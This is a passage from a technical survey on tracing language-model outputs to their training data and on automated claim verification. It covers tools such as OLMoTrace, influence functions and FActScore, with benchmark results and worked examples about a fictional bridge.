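The matches are sometimes useless for checking a claim. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself. In its reasoning, the model falsely wrote that he had co-founded "co:here" and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched stock phrases in the answer rather than the claims that needed checking. One such phrase, "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", came from a document about a man named Matt Hall, and none of the documents shown had anything to do with Willison.

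If a model wrote that the Arlen Bridge opened in 1932, OLMoTrace could highlight "The Arlen Bridge opened in" and show four documents that give other years. A user would find the error by reading the documents, but would miss it if they took the highlight as confirmation of the date.

The absence of a match is also weak evidence. HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* recommends the tool for spotting possible hallucinations, on the grounds that they have no verbatim match. But Zhang and colleagues found that much ordinary language has no match either. They searched the 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama for every run of five tokens in the questions of NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and 44.4% never occurred. For runs of four tokens, the figure was 21.1%. One missing phrase, "asked king to send him", contains only common words.

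Exact matching is most useful for fixed wording that a model repeats. HKUST Library reports that Ai2 traced one model's false claim that its knowledge cutoff was August 2023 to its post-training data. A search of the pretraining text alone would have missed the source. Ai2 then used the finding to refine a larger model.

### Faster and looser searches

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) rebuilt OLMoTrace's method as SimpleTrace, an open program that checks large batches of outputs faster and fixes a flaw in how the method merges spans. They indexed the roughly 6 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data, which took 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours and 52 terabytes. On this index, SimpleTrace processed 64 passages in 7.4 seconds, while their reconstruction of OLMoTrace took 141 seconds.

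When OLMoTrace merges overlapping spans, the result may be a string that no document contains. Suppose a model writes the false sentence "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1925". The corpus has documents that contain "The Arlen Bridge opened in" and another that says a school "opened in 1925". These two spans overlap, so if both pass OLMoTrace's filter, the highlight covers the whole false sentence. SimpleTrace merges spans only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus.

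Barmina and colleagues also measured how much of a model's output occurs verbatim in its training data. They gave three open models ordinary sentences to continue. The longest match in each continuation averaged 13 to 18 tokens, and at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were at least 50 tokens long and copied in full. Most outputs that matched in full were short phrases such as "Thank you!" An exact search will therefore usually find pieces of an answer, and someone still has to check whether the documents support the whole answer.

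Changes in wording can break the match between an output and its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, a 2026 paper on tracing code, tested OLMoTrace on programs whose variables and functions had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens. Longer snippets contained more of the new names, which split the matching text into short pieces that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first.

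*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for ordinary language with a search that also accepts similar words. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways have similar vectors. For the query "olympics gold medal", the program starts with words similar to "olympics" and discards any that the corpus doesn't contain. It extends the remaining ones with words similar to "gold", discards the combinations that never occur, and does the same for "medal". Discarding at every step keeps the number of candidates manageable. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. The program can also add or drop words, with only a small penalty if they are uninformative, such as "the".

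A search that matches words by vector similarity should find "Traffic first crossed the Arlen Bridge in 1931" more easily than an exact search would, but it may also return passages that contradict the claim being checked. In one of Yoneda and colleagues' examples, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of 0.62, although a claim about one may be false of the other. Years such as 1931 and 1932 probably have similar vectors too. A checker still has to read the documents that a looser search returns, and there are more of them.

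### Whether common answers are more often right

A corpus search can also count how often the words of a question and its answer occur, which might help predict errors. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nikhil Kandpal and others, which found that models answer questions less accurately when the people, places and things involved are rare in the pretraining data, and that the relationship is causal. The singleton bound gives one reason to expect this for arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

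Zhang and colleagues tested whether counts can detect individual errors, using two RedPajama models and the 1.3 trillion tokens described earlier. The models answered TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions from memory and CoQA questions using a supplied passage. The main results are for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose answers had to match a reference answer exactly to be marked correct.

The researchers counted runs of one to five tokens in each question, and shorter runs in each answer. They also counted key phrases that GPT-4o picked out of the questions, such as "Communist Manifesto". Taken alone, the counts were weak predictors. For the two sets that models answered from memory, the question's counts reached an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. On CoQA, those counts had no measurable predictive value. However, the answer's frequency was a strong predictor on CoQA, though less so under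 a more lenient standard of correctness.

Next, they trained classifiers to separate hallucinations from correct answers. One group used only the answer's likelihood, averaged over its tokens. The other group also used the question's likelihood and the most useful counts, either as raw totals or as scores from their RedPajama counting model. Half the answers were hallucinations, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation over five runs, in percent.

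| Questions | Classifier | Likelihood only | With raw counts | With counting-model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | single cut-off | 76.2 ± 1.8 | – | – |
| TriviaQA | decision tree, depth 3 | 77.3 ± 2.6 | 78.1 ± 2.6 | 77.2 ± 2.5 |
| TriviaQA | decision tree, depth 7 | 75.8 ± 1.7 | 77.8 ± 1.4 | 75.9 ± 2.5 |
| TriviaQA | neural network | 77.6 ± 2.3 | 78.1 ± 1.8 | 77.1 ± 1.6 |
| NQ-Open | single cut-off | 64.2 ± 12.6 | – | – |
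| NQ-Open | decision tree, depth 3 | 58.8 ± 7.6 | 72.7 ± 5.7 | 55.2 ± 14.1 |
| NQ-Open | decision tree, depth 7 | 55.2 ± 8.9 | 73.3 ± 6.6 | 61.2 ± 11.2 |
| NQ-Open | neural network | 54.6 ± 11.1 | 58.8 ± 10.2 | 58.2 ± 13.6 |
| CoQA | single cut-off | 69.7 ± 1.2 | – | – |
| CoQA | decision tree, depth 3 | 71.2 ± 1.2 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 71.2 ± 0.8 |
| CoQA | decision tree, depth 7 | 70.1 ± 2.0 | 70.5 ± 1.5 | 70.8 ± 1.7 |
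| CoQA | neural network | 70.7 ± 1.3 | 70.4 ± 2.0 | 71.4 ± 1.2 |

On TriviaQA, adding raw counts improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, about as much as results varied between runs. On NQ-Open, the decision trees gained 14 to 18 points. However, a single cut-off on likelihood did better than the trees that used only likelihood, and the gain over that cut-off is about 9 points. The NQ-Open averages are also consistent with test sets of only about 33 questions, where one question changes accuracy by 3 points.

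Another check confirms that the NQ-Open results are unstable. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 trees on resampled versions of the training data. All 200 agreed on none of the test questions when they used likelihood alone, and on 6% of them when they also used the counts.

Very common answers were often wrong. The prompts included sample questions and answers marked "Q:" and "A:", and the model sometimes continued this pattern instead of answering. Asked when the Tower of London was finished, it wrote "Q:", a string that is very common in web text and that the model can give a fairly high likelihood. Among less common answers, which were mostly real names, those with higher counts were more often correct.

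One of the decision trees placed 57 hallucinations in a single branch for answers with scores in a particular range, and every published example answer from that branch is "Q:". The counts may therefore partly detect a formatting failure, which a simple filter could catch and newer models should rarely produce.

Word counts also miss the relation between the words. In a web corpus, "1931" and "1932" both occur millions of times, whichever year the bridge opened. Counting the whole sentence would solve this problem, but most sentences a model writes don't occur in the corpus.

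### Sorting errors by what the corpus contains

Instead of counting words, one can take a false claim and look for the facts behind it. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, did this with errors from a benchmark of 10,923 prompts, which they gave to 14 models. For questions without a source text, they defined a hallucination as a claim that disagrees with established knowledge, so the standard is truth. They divided the errors into three types:

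- Type A: the correct fact was in the pretraining data.
- Type B: an incorrect fact was in the data, or a correct one that the model took out of context.
- Type C: neither was in the data.

An error can be both type A, where the corpus contains the right answer, and type B, where it contains the model's wrong answer. For example, if the Arlen Bridge opened in 1913 but the corpus gives both 1913 and 1931 as the year, a model's answer of 1931 is both types. An answer of 1932, which no document gives, is only type A. If the model names Thomas Reed as the bridge's designer, the error is type C, because no document names any designer.

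The results differ greatly between subjects. In one task, models wrote Python programs, and a program checked whether the software packages they imported were in the official Python index. The researchers then searched for the nonexistent packages in web text:

| Model | Corpus searched | Invented packages found there |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma (its own corpus) | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama 2 7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
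| Llama 2 13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama 2 70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama 3 8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

The result for OLMo is the lowest and the most reliable, because OLMo is the only one of these models whose developer had published the training data. For the others, the researchers used public web collections as stand-ins. A package name missing from C4 may still have been in Llama's real corpus, and a name found in OpenWebText may not have been in GPT-4's. The high figure for Llama 3 70B is also based on only 29 packages.

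A package name found in the corpus isn't always a mistake there. Some names belonged to private files within a project, and others to functions, outdated packages or programs in other languages. In these cases, the original code may have been correct, and the model used the name where it didn't apply. Other packages exist but are listed in the index under a different name. For example, programmers install "djangorestframework" but import it as "rest_framework", so the benchmark may have marked some working code as a hallucination.

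A task about US senators produced mostly type A errors. Models had to say whether any senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the right answer was always no. They often said yes and named a senator who had not attended that college. For the Llama models, C4 often contained a Wikipedia article with the senator's correct education, so the fact was probably available in training, but the model failed to use it.

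In another task, the researchers asked models about famous meetings between people who were never alive at the same time, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. They examined 100 invented meetings from each of three models. They counted an error as type B if both names appeared in a single document, which can overcount this type because a document can name two people without describing a meeting. Even so, the names rarely appeared together, so the models were probably not repeating stories they had read. The split between types A and C is less informative here because it depended on whether documents gave both people's dates of birth and death, and a model would still have to infer from those dates that the two could not have met.

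The types matter because they call for different remedies. If the right fact is in the corpus, letting the model search for it may help. If the corpus contains only the wrong fact, the search could return the same mistake, and if it contains neither, the model should decline to answer. Ravichander and colleagues expect that reducing hallucinations will require combining several methods. They also acknowledge that their tracing is limited, because a corpus can imply a fact without stating it, and finding a false statement in the data doesn't prove that it caused the error.

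### Which documents changed the answer

Testing for a cause means asking what the model would have answered without a particular document. For the counting model of the Arlen Bridge, this is easy. One deletes the document, counts again and applies the same smoothing rule:

| Documents deleted | Probability of 1931 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4/8 = 0.50 | – |
| 1 | 3/7 = 0.43 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 4/7 = 0.57 | +0.07 |
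| 5 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/5 = 0.20 | −0.30 |

Document 4 doesn't mention 1931, so a search for "1931" would miss it. But the document affects the probability of 1931 as much as document 1 does, in the opposite direction.

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect from the finished model. They use the loss of a text, which is the negative logarithm of its likelihood, so a lower loss means a more likely text. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training on a document moves the parameters a small step against the document's gradient. This changes the answer's loss by approximately

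−(step size) × (document's gradient · answer's gradient)

The dot product multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two gradients and adds the results. Suppose a model has two parameters, the answer's gradient is (3, −1), and the step size is 0.01. For a document with gradient (2, 0), the dot product is 6, so training on it lowers the answer's loss by 0.06 and makes the answer more likely. For a document with gradient (−1, 2), the dot product is −5, so training on it raises the loss by 0.05. Full influence functions also correct for the curvature of the loss. This requires a matrix called the Hessian, which is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

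*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) extends this method to a model with 8 billion parameters and its entire training corpus, the 160 billion tokens of C4. This version, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers and scales all gradients to the same length. Without this scaling, long irrelevant passages dominate the results because their gradients are large. The index takes up 87 terabytes, while a suffix array for the same corpus would take up a little over 1 terabyte at 7 bytes per token.

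For 5,415 facts, such as the city where Cadillac was founded, they compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a model that searches by meaning. They used another model to judge whether the passages each method found stated the fact. They also measured how many percentage points the probability of the correct answer rose after one more training step on a retrieved passage, averaged over the top ten passages.

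| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Ordinary text search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the model's answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on the sentences TrackStar chose raised the probability of the answer by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences known to state the fact. This counts against an assumption behind OLMoTrace that documents sharing words with an answer are likely to have influenced it.

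Many of the influential passages supported an answer without stating it. The model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" to complete a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died, and the most influential passage was about a California professor whose first name is Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the place from the name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. Other influential passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement for the question about Cadillac.

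The results also depended on how common a fact was. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the top passages stated the fact. For rarer facts, more of the top passages matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model relies on general associations when its training data contains little about a subject. Passages that stated the fact were also less common for the most frequent facts. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these facts early in training, so their gradients were small by the end. The same effect could make the extra training step underestimate the influence of documents that the model had already learned from.

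They also looked for the source of the model's wrong answers to 1,592 of the questions. For 28.5% of these, at least one of the top passages supported the answer, but many of those answers turned out to be correct alternatives. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the reference answer was "comedian". Most of the other passages contained only part of the relevant names. This suggests that the model was more often guessing from partial information than repeating a false statement, as also seemed to be the case with the invented meetings.

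The gap between influence and support may be smaller in better models. The passages TrackStar retrieved stated the fact more often as models grew and trained on more text, though the largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters. BM25 has an advantage in such tests because the question and the supporting passage usually share words. *DATE-LM* (2025) removed much of this advantage by consistently corrupting the labels in its test data, and influence methods then did better than BM25 at finding the source of a fact.

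More recent studies raise doubts about how to interpret influence scores. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not check whether high-scoring documents had the property of interest. A document might score highly because it shares some other feature with the question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing documents or changing their weight in training.

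*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses controlled sets of facts to vary the number of redundant and distracting documents, and finds that both make it harder to trace a fact to its source. The counting model shows why redundancy would have this effect. If 3,000 documents gave 1931 and 1,000 gave 1913, deleting one of the 3,000 would lower the probability of 1931 by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, even though the 3,000 together are the reason for the answer.

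Influence methods may therefore be more reliable for groups of documents than for single ones. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty estimated the influence of 5.68 million documents, about 0.5% of Olmo 3's pretraining collection, on the model's answers to four benchmarks. Literature and other writing about people had an unusually strong influence on a test of social reasoning. Matlin and Chakraborty then made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, and its score on that test fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This is direct evidence that the influence scores identified text that mattered for a general ability, but it doesn't show that they can do the same for a particular claim.

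## Judging whether documents support each claim

A search can return documents that share words with an answer but don't support it, so a person or program has to read them and check. Automatic verifiers usually split the answer into claims, reword each claim so that it makes sense alone, and retrieve documents. They then judge whether the documents support the claim, and keep, revise or withdraw it.

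Three systems established this pattern. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) searches for evidence about a passage and edits the parts that disagree with what it finds. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scores biographies by the percentage of their claims that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) checks each claim with Google Search.

| | RARR | FActScore | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
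| Unit it checks | questions about the passage | single claims | single claims |
| Documents | web pages | Wikipedia | search-result snippets |
| If the documents are silent | leaves the text alone | counts the claim as unsupported | counts the claim as unsupported |
| Output | an edited passage with evidence | a percentage | counts of supported and unsupported claims |

### Splitting the answer

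A sentence is usually too large a unit to check. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Their metric, FActScore, is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Suppose a model writes, "Edith Marlow designed the Arlen Bridge, which opened in 1932. She also designed the town hall." These two sentences contain three claims. If the reference supports only the first claim, the FActScore is 1/3.

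The third claim, "She also designed the town hall", is useless as a search query until someone replaces "she" with "Edith Marlow" and names the town. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) formally requires that a reader be able to interpret each claim in isolation. Rewording can introduce errors. If the answer was "One travel site gives 1931 as the opening year", a poor splitter may produce "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931", a claim that isn't in the answer.

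*ElementCheck* (2026) argues that language models often add noise when they split sentences, so it splits a sentence further only when it is hard to check whole. *EAVer* (2026) argues against checking every claim separately because related claims then trigger the same searches repeatedly. Its program groups related claims, searches only when it is not already confident, and stores the evidence for reuse.

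The percentage of supported claims also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that makes accurate claims but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

### Finding the documents

A search query that contains the claim being checked tends to find pages that repeat it. Gao and colleagues compared two kinds of query for the sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches." Searching for the sentence itself found an article that agreed with it, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

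RARR has a language model write questions about every part of a passage. For each question, it fetches five web pages, cuts them into overlapping stretches of four sentences, and keeps the stretch that a separate model ranks most relevant. In a manual check of 40 passages, more than 80% had questions that covered everything that needed checking. The search worked best for named people, films and events, and did badly on claims too obvious for anyone to have written down, such as "Video games require electricity."

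Retrieval can also miss evidence that is in an unexpected place. Annotators for FActScore labeled a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* as unsupported. The supporting evidence is in Wikipedia's article on the newspaper, not the one on Arbore.

SAFE reads only the snippets on Google's results page, which often lack context. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which SAFE ran five searches on a single claim, got repetitive snippets, and wrongly accepted that the film *City of God* had been nominated for 50 Academy Awards. A rival method ran one search, read the top five results carefully, and judged the claim correctly.

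Searching is also expensive. *FIRE* (2024) ran SAFE on 559 claims with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The searches cost $2.93 and the language model $0.43, or about 0.6 cents per claim in total. The job took 4.25 hours, or 27 seconds per claim. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that using whole sentences as search queries and judging many claims at once cut the average time to check a response from about 104 seconds to 23.

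### Support, contradiction and silence

A document can support a claim, contradict it or not address it. The archive's statement that the Arlen Bridge opened in 1913 contradicts the answer 1932 but does not mention Edith Marlow. Many verifiers and test sets label both contradicted and unaddressed claims "unsupported". This is reasonable for finding claims that need a source, but it does not distinguish a probable error from a fact that nobody has looked up properly.

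RARR and FActScore differ on claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. RARR leaves them unchanged, so it would keep the name of an invented engineer whom no page mentions. FActScore counts them as errors, and would do so even for the true claim about Marlow. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by Perplexity, an assistant that searches the web, that annotators had marked as unsupported. Thirteen directly contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were things Wikipedia would probably have mentioned if they were true, such as that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. The annotators had marked three others by mistake.

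The judge is either a small classifier trained to recognize entailment or a general language model given instructions. FActScore's automatic version gives a model the retrieved passages, followed by the claim and "True or False?", and reads its answer. People found 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims to be supported. When ChatGPT judged the same claims, the figure was 82.1% from memory alone, but 47.6% with Wikipedia passages, much closer to the human result.

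Min and colleagues report that their best automatic scores were within 2 percentage points of the human scores. These scores are averages, so wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. Tossing a coin for each claim would have given InstructGPT a score of 50%, which is 7.5 points off, while one of the automatic judges that used Wikipedia was off by 14.1. A close average therefore doesn't guarantee that the individual verdicts are right, which is what someone checking a particular answer needs.

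People do not always agree on whether a document supports a claim. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) re-examined 1,749 test items and found that 6.7% had wrong labels and another 9.1% were ambiguous. Some verdicts depended on background knowledge missing from the document, such as that H₂O is water, and others depended on how much rounding to allow. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of the tested models.

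### Revising or withdrawing a claim

After judging a claim, a system can keep it, correct it, delete it or mark it as doubtful. RARR uses a language model to correct claims. For each piece of evidence, the model writes out what the passage and the evidence each imply about the question, then decides whether they disagree. If they do, it identifies the words that cause the disagreement and changes as little as possible. RARR rejects any edit that alters more than 50 characters or more than half the passage.

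Gao and colleagues tested this on passages from Google's PaLM and LaMDA models. Annotators judged what share of the sentences the evidence fully supported before and after editing. They also judged whether the edited passage kept the original's intent.

| Passages | Supported before | Supported after | Intent preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
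| Replies in conversations | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% |

Even after editing, the evidence fully supported fewer than half the sentences. An older editing program reached higher percentages on all three sets, but often by reducing the passage to one sentence, and it preserved the intent in at most 40% of cases. Deleting everything doubtful can leave a well-supported text that no longer answers the question.

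Some of RARR's edits made correct statements false. One passage correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* had aired on NBC. RARR found a page promoting the show on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV. In another case, it corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four per hand, but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. Revising one claim can undermine others that depend on it, so a careful system would check the whole answer again.

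### The best verifiers of 2026

The main public test of the judging step is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labeled claims as supported or unsupported by a given document. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* calls the task "grounded factuality." A claim that is true but missing from the document counts as unsupported. The benchmark scores verifiers on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of supported claims they accept and the percentage of unsupported claims they reject, so guessing scores 50%.

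In November 2026, the best verifiers scored about 79.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) combined three models from different companies and scored 79.51% on 29,320 claims. Nimble-v4-max, a single model with 27 billion parameters, scored 79.45%. The difference is far smaller than both the margin of error and the share of wrong labels that *Verifying the Verifiers* found in its own test items. Hobbs and Hinson work for the company that makes GauntletScore, but they finalized the system before the test and ran it only once.

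GauntletScore's results varied widely between datasets. It reached 91% on one but only 60% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, where none of the six best published systems did much better. Two of its component models, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. Because GauntletScore counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it, it rejected fewer supported claims than its strictest component but also missed more unsupported ones.

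Balanced accuracy can hide this kind of trade-off. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tests Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. It also tests a combination that sends a claim to Astra only when Jev is unsure.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims it accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
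|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | $10.70 |
| Jev, then Astra when unsure | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

With so few claims, the systems' accuracies are too close to rank them, but Jev accepted many more unsupported claims than Astra, at less than a hundredth of the cost. Combining the two saved money only because it used Astra less. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked equally well, so Jev's confidence helped little in choosing which verdicts to double-check. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for a company that builds chatbots, told Astra not to write out any reasoning, which may have hurt its performance.

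A small model can also match a large one if the user can adjust the cut-off. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) tested a verifier with 3 billion parameters that runs on a local machine. On 208 scientific claims, it had an AUROC of 0.88, and GPT-4o had 0.87. At its chosen cut-off, the small model accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. Another checker accepted 50% and caught 92%. Which balance is better depends on whether a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

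All these tests supply the right document, so they measure only the judging step. Hobbs and Hinson switched off GauntletScore's web search for their test. *RefVerifier* (2026) tested a complete pipeline on eight real scientific manuscripts, using GPT-5.6 Terra to check whether 153 citations supported the text. The pipeline matched citations to the reference list without error, but it chose the correct final verdict from four labels only 71% of the time.

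### What a flag is worth

The errors of the separate steps add up. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, of which 2 are false. Retrieval finds a supporting document for 90% of the true claims, and the judge is right 95% of the time. The verifier flags every claim for which it finds no document, and no document supports either of the false claims. On average:

| Claims | Number | Passed | Flagged |
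|---|---|---|---|
| True, document found | 16.2 | 15.39 | 0.81 |
| True, no document found | 1.8 | 0 | 1.80 |
| False | 2 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Total | 20 | 15.49 | 4.51 |

The verifier flags about 4.5 claims, of which about 1.9 are false, so more than half the flags are false alarms even though each step seems accurate. Only about 0.6% of the claims that pass are false, compared with 10% of the claims in the original answer.

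Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most:

| Change | Claims flagged | False claims among them | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 1.9 | 42% |
| Retrieval finds 99% instead of 90% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 64% |
| The judge is always right | 3.8 | 2.0 | 53% |
| The judge accepts 89% of supported claims and catches 67% of unsupported ones | 4.9 | 1.3 | 27% |
| Only 1% of claims are false | 3.1 | 0.2 | 6% |

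Here better retrieval would help more than a perfect judge, because most of the false alarms are true claims for which the search found nothing. The rates of 89% and 67% are those of GauntletScore's two cheaper components, and a verifier with such a judge misses a third of the errors. Verifiers become less useful as models improve because nearly all flags are false alarms when errors are rare, as the last row shows. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that check citations, reaches the same conclusion and recommends paying for language models as checkers only where errors are common or where a person reviews the flags.

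SAFE's results are in the same range. With GPT-4o as the judge, it caught between 60% and 77% of the false claims in the three datasets that *FIRE* used, and between 66% and 72% of the claims it flagged were false. GPT-4o without search did about as well on one dataset, better on another and clearly worse on the third. Searching therefore does not always improve a strong model's judgments, perhaps because poor search results can mislead it.

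### Other documents in place of the training data

Most leading models' training data is private, so a verifier usually compares claims with Wikipedia, the live web or an organization's own files. This measures agreement with those documents, which may differ from what the model learned.

Suppose a model trained on the five Arlen documents answers that the bridge opened in 1931, but Wikipedia gives 1913. The verifier reports a contradiction, although three of the training documents support the answer. Now suppose the model guesses that Edith Marlow designed the bridge, and a local historian named her as the designer on a web page last month. The verifier reports support, although no training document mentions her. Both verdicts help someone who wants to know about the bridge, but neither shows whether the answer is consistent with the training data.

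Min and colleagues define support relative to whatever source users trust, and chose Wikipedia because it covers many people and is fairly consistent. For the HALoGEN benchmark, Ravichander and colleagues chose a different reference for each task, such as the index of Python packages for code and the Semantic Scholar database for scientific references. They note that another choice could change the verdicts. A lookup in Semantic Scholar can confirm that a cited paper exists, but not that it supports the claim.

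The choice of reference can affect the count of unsupported claims, which a check is meant to find, more than the count of supported ones. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google Search with Wikipedia in SAFE's procedure and compared the results. The correlation between them was 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported claims.

A claim checked against the web could pass on one platform and fail on another because their search engines return different pages. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's.

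A stand-in for the training data can still provide indirect evidence about training. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, as one would expect if its training data contained less about them. This pattern across many biographies can't show where any one claim came from. For models with public training data, a verifier could use exact matching or a looser search to find candidate training documents, then judge whether they support the claim. It would face the same problems in a much larger collection, where the search could miss relevant documents or the documents might not address the claim.

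### Conflicting, outdated and copied sources

FActScore's definition assumes that the reference does not contradict itself. This is mostly true of Wikipedia, but Min and colleagues found an article in which a table credited a film with one award for a debut director and the text credited it with several. The search assistant had repeated the text's error, and a verifier that retrieved only the text would have marked the false claim as supported.

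A verifier generally has to read more than one passage per claim to detect a conflict, and it then needs a rule for resolving it. Preferring the newest page would have given the right answer about peaches. The same rule can fail for the claim about the original broadcast of *In the Heat of the Night*, because the page about reruns describes the present. The relevant date is the one the claim refers to, but many claims don't state it.

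Copied pages are a harder problem because they look like independent confirmation. Suppose the Arlen Bridge opened in either 1913 or 1931, and a verifier starts with even odds. It multiplies the odds of a year by 4 for each travel site that gives that year, and by 20 if the town archive does. If three independent sites give 1931 and the archive gives 1913, the odds for 1931 are 64 to 20 (4 × 4 × 4 = 64), a probability of 76%. If two of the sites copied the third, the three should count as one. The odds for 1931 are then 4 to 20, a probability of 17%.

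GauntletScore uses a rule of this kind. It starts at even odds, limits how much any one answer can change them, and counts evidence with a shared origin once. In normal use, it also gives more weight to better types of source. However, the published score does not show how well it weighs conflicting pages, because the benchmark supplied only one text per claim. Recognizing a shared origin is the difficult part, because a site that rewords another is much harder to detect than one that copies its sentences exactly.

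Machine-written pages make this worse, because the copying can start with the error being checked. If a chatbot answers that the bridge opened in 1932 and someone publishes the answer in a travel guide, a later search can find the guide as support for that date. The judge would be correct that the page supports the claim, and several guides written with the same chatbot would look like independent sources. A verifier can reduce the risk by looking for pages older than the model, or for the record on which a page relies, such as an entry in the town archive. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes retrieval-based methods as effective against factual errors but extremely sensitive to the quality of the outside source.

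### Assistants that search and cite

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and link their sentences to sources. Readers can follow the links, which makes these answers easier to check than answers from memory. But a link may be dead or invented, and a real page may not support the sentence that cites it.

Invented links are becoming uncommon. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Between 5% and 18% of the systems' links did not work. Between 3% and 13% were also missing from the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed, though the archive may have missed some real pages. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers, the share of dead links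 fell below 1%. In the more recent conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, 1–2% of cited links were invented.

Much more often, the page exists but doesn't support the sentence. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with citations, then used another language model to compare each cited sentence with its page. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the page supported the sentence in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases.

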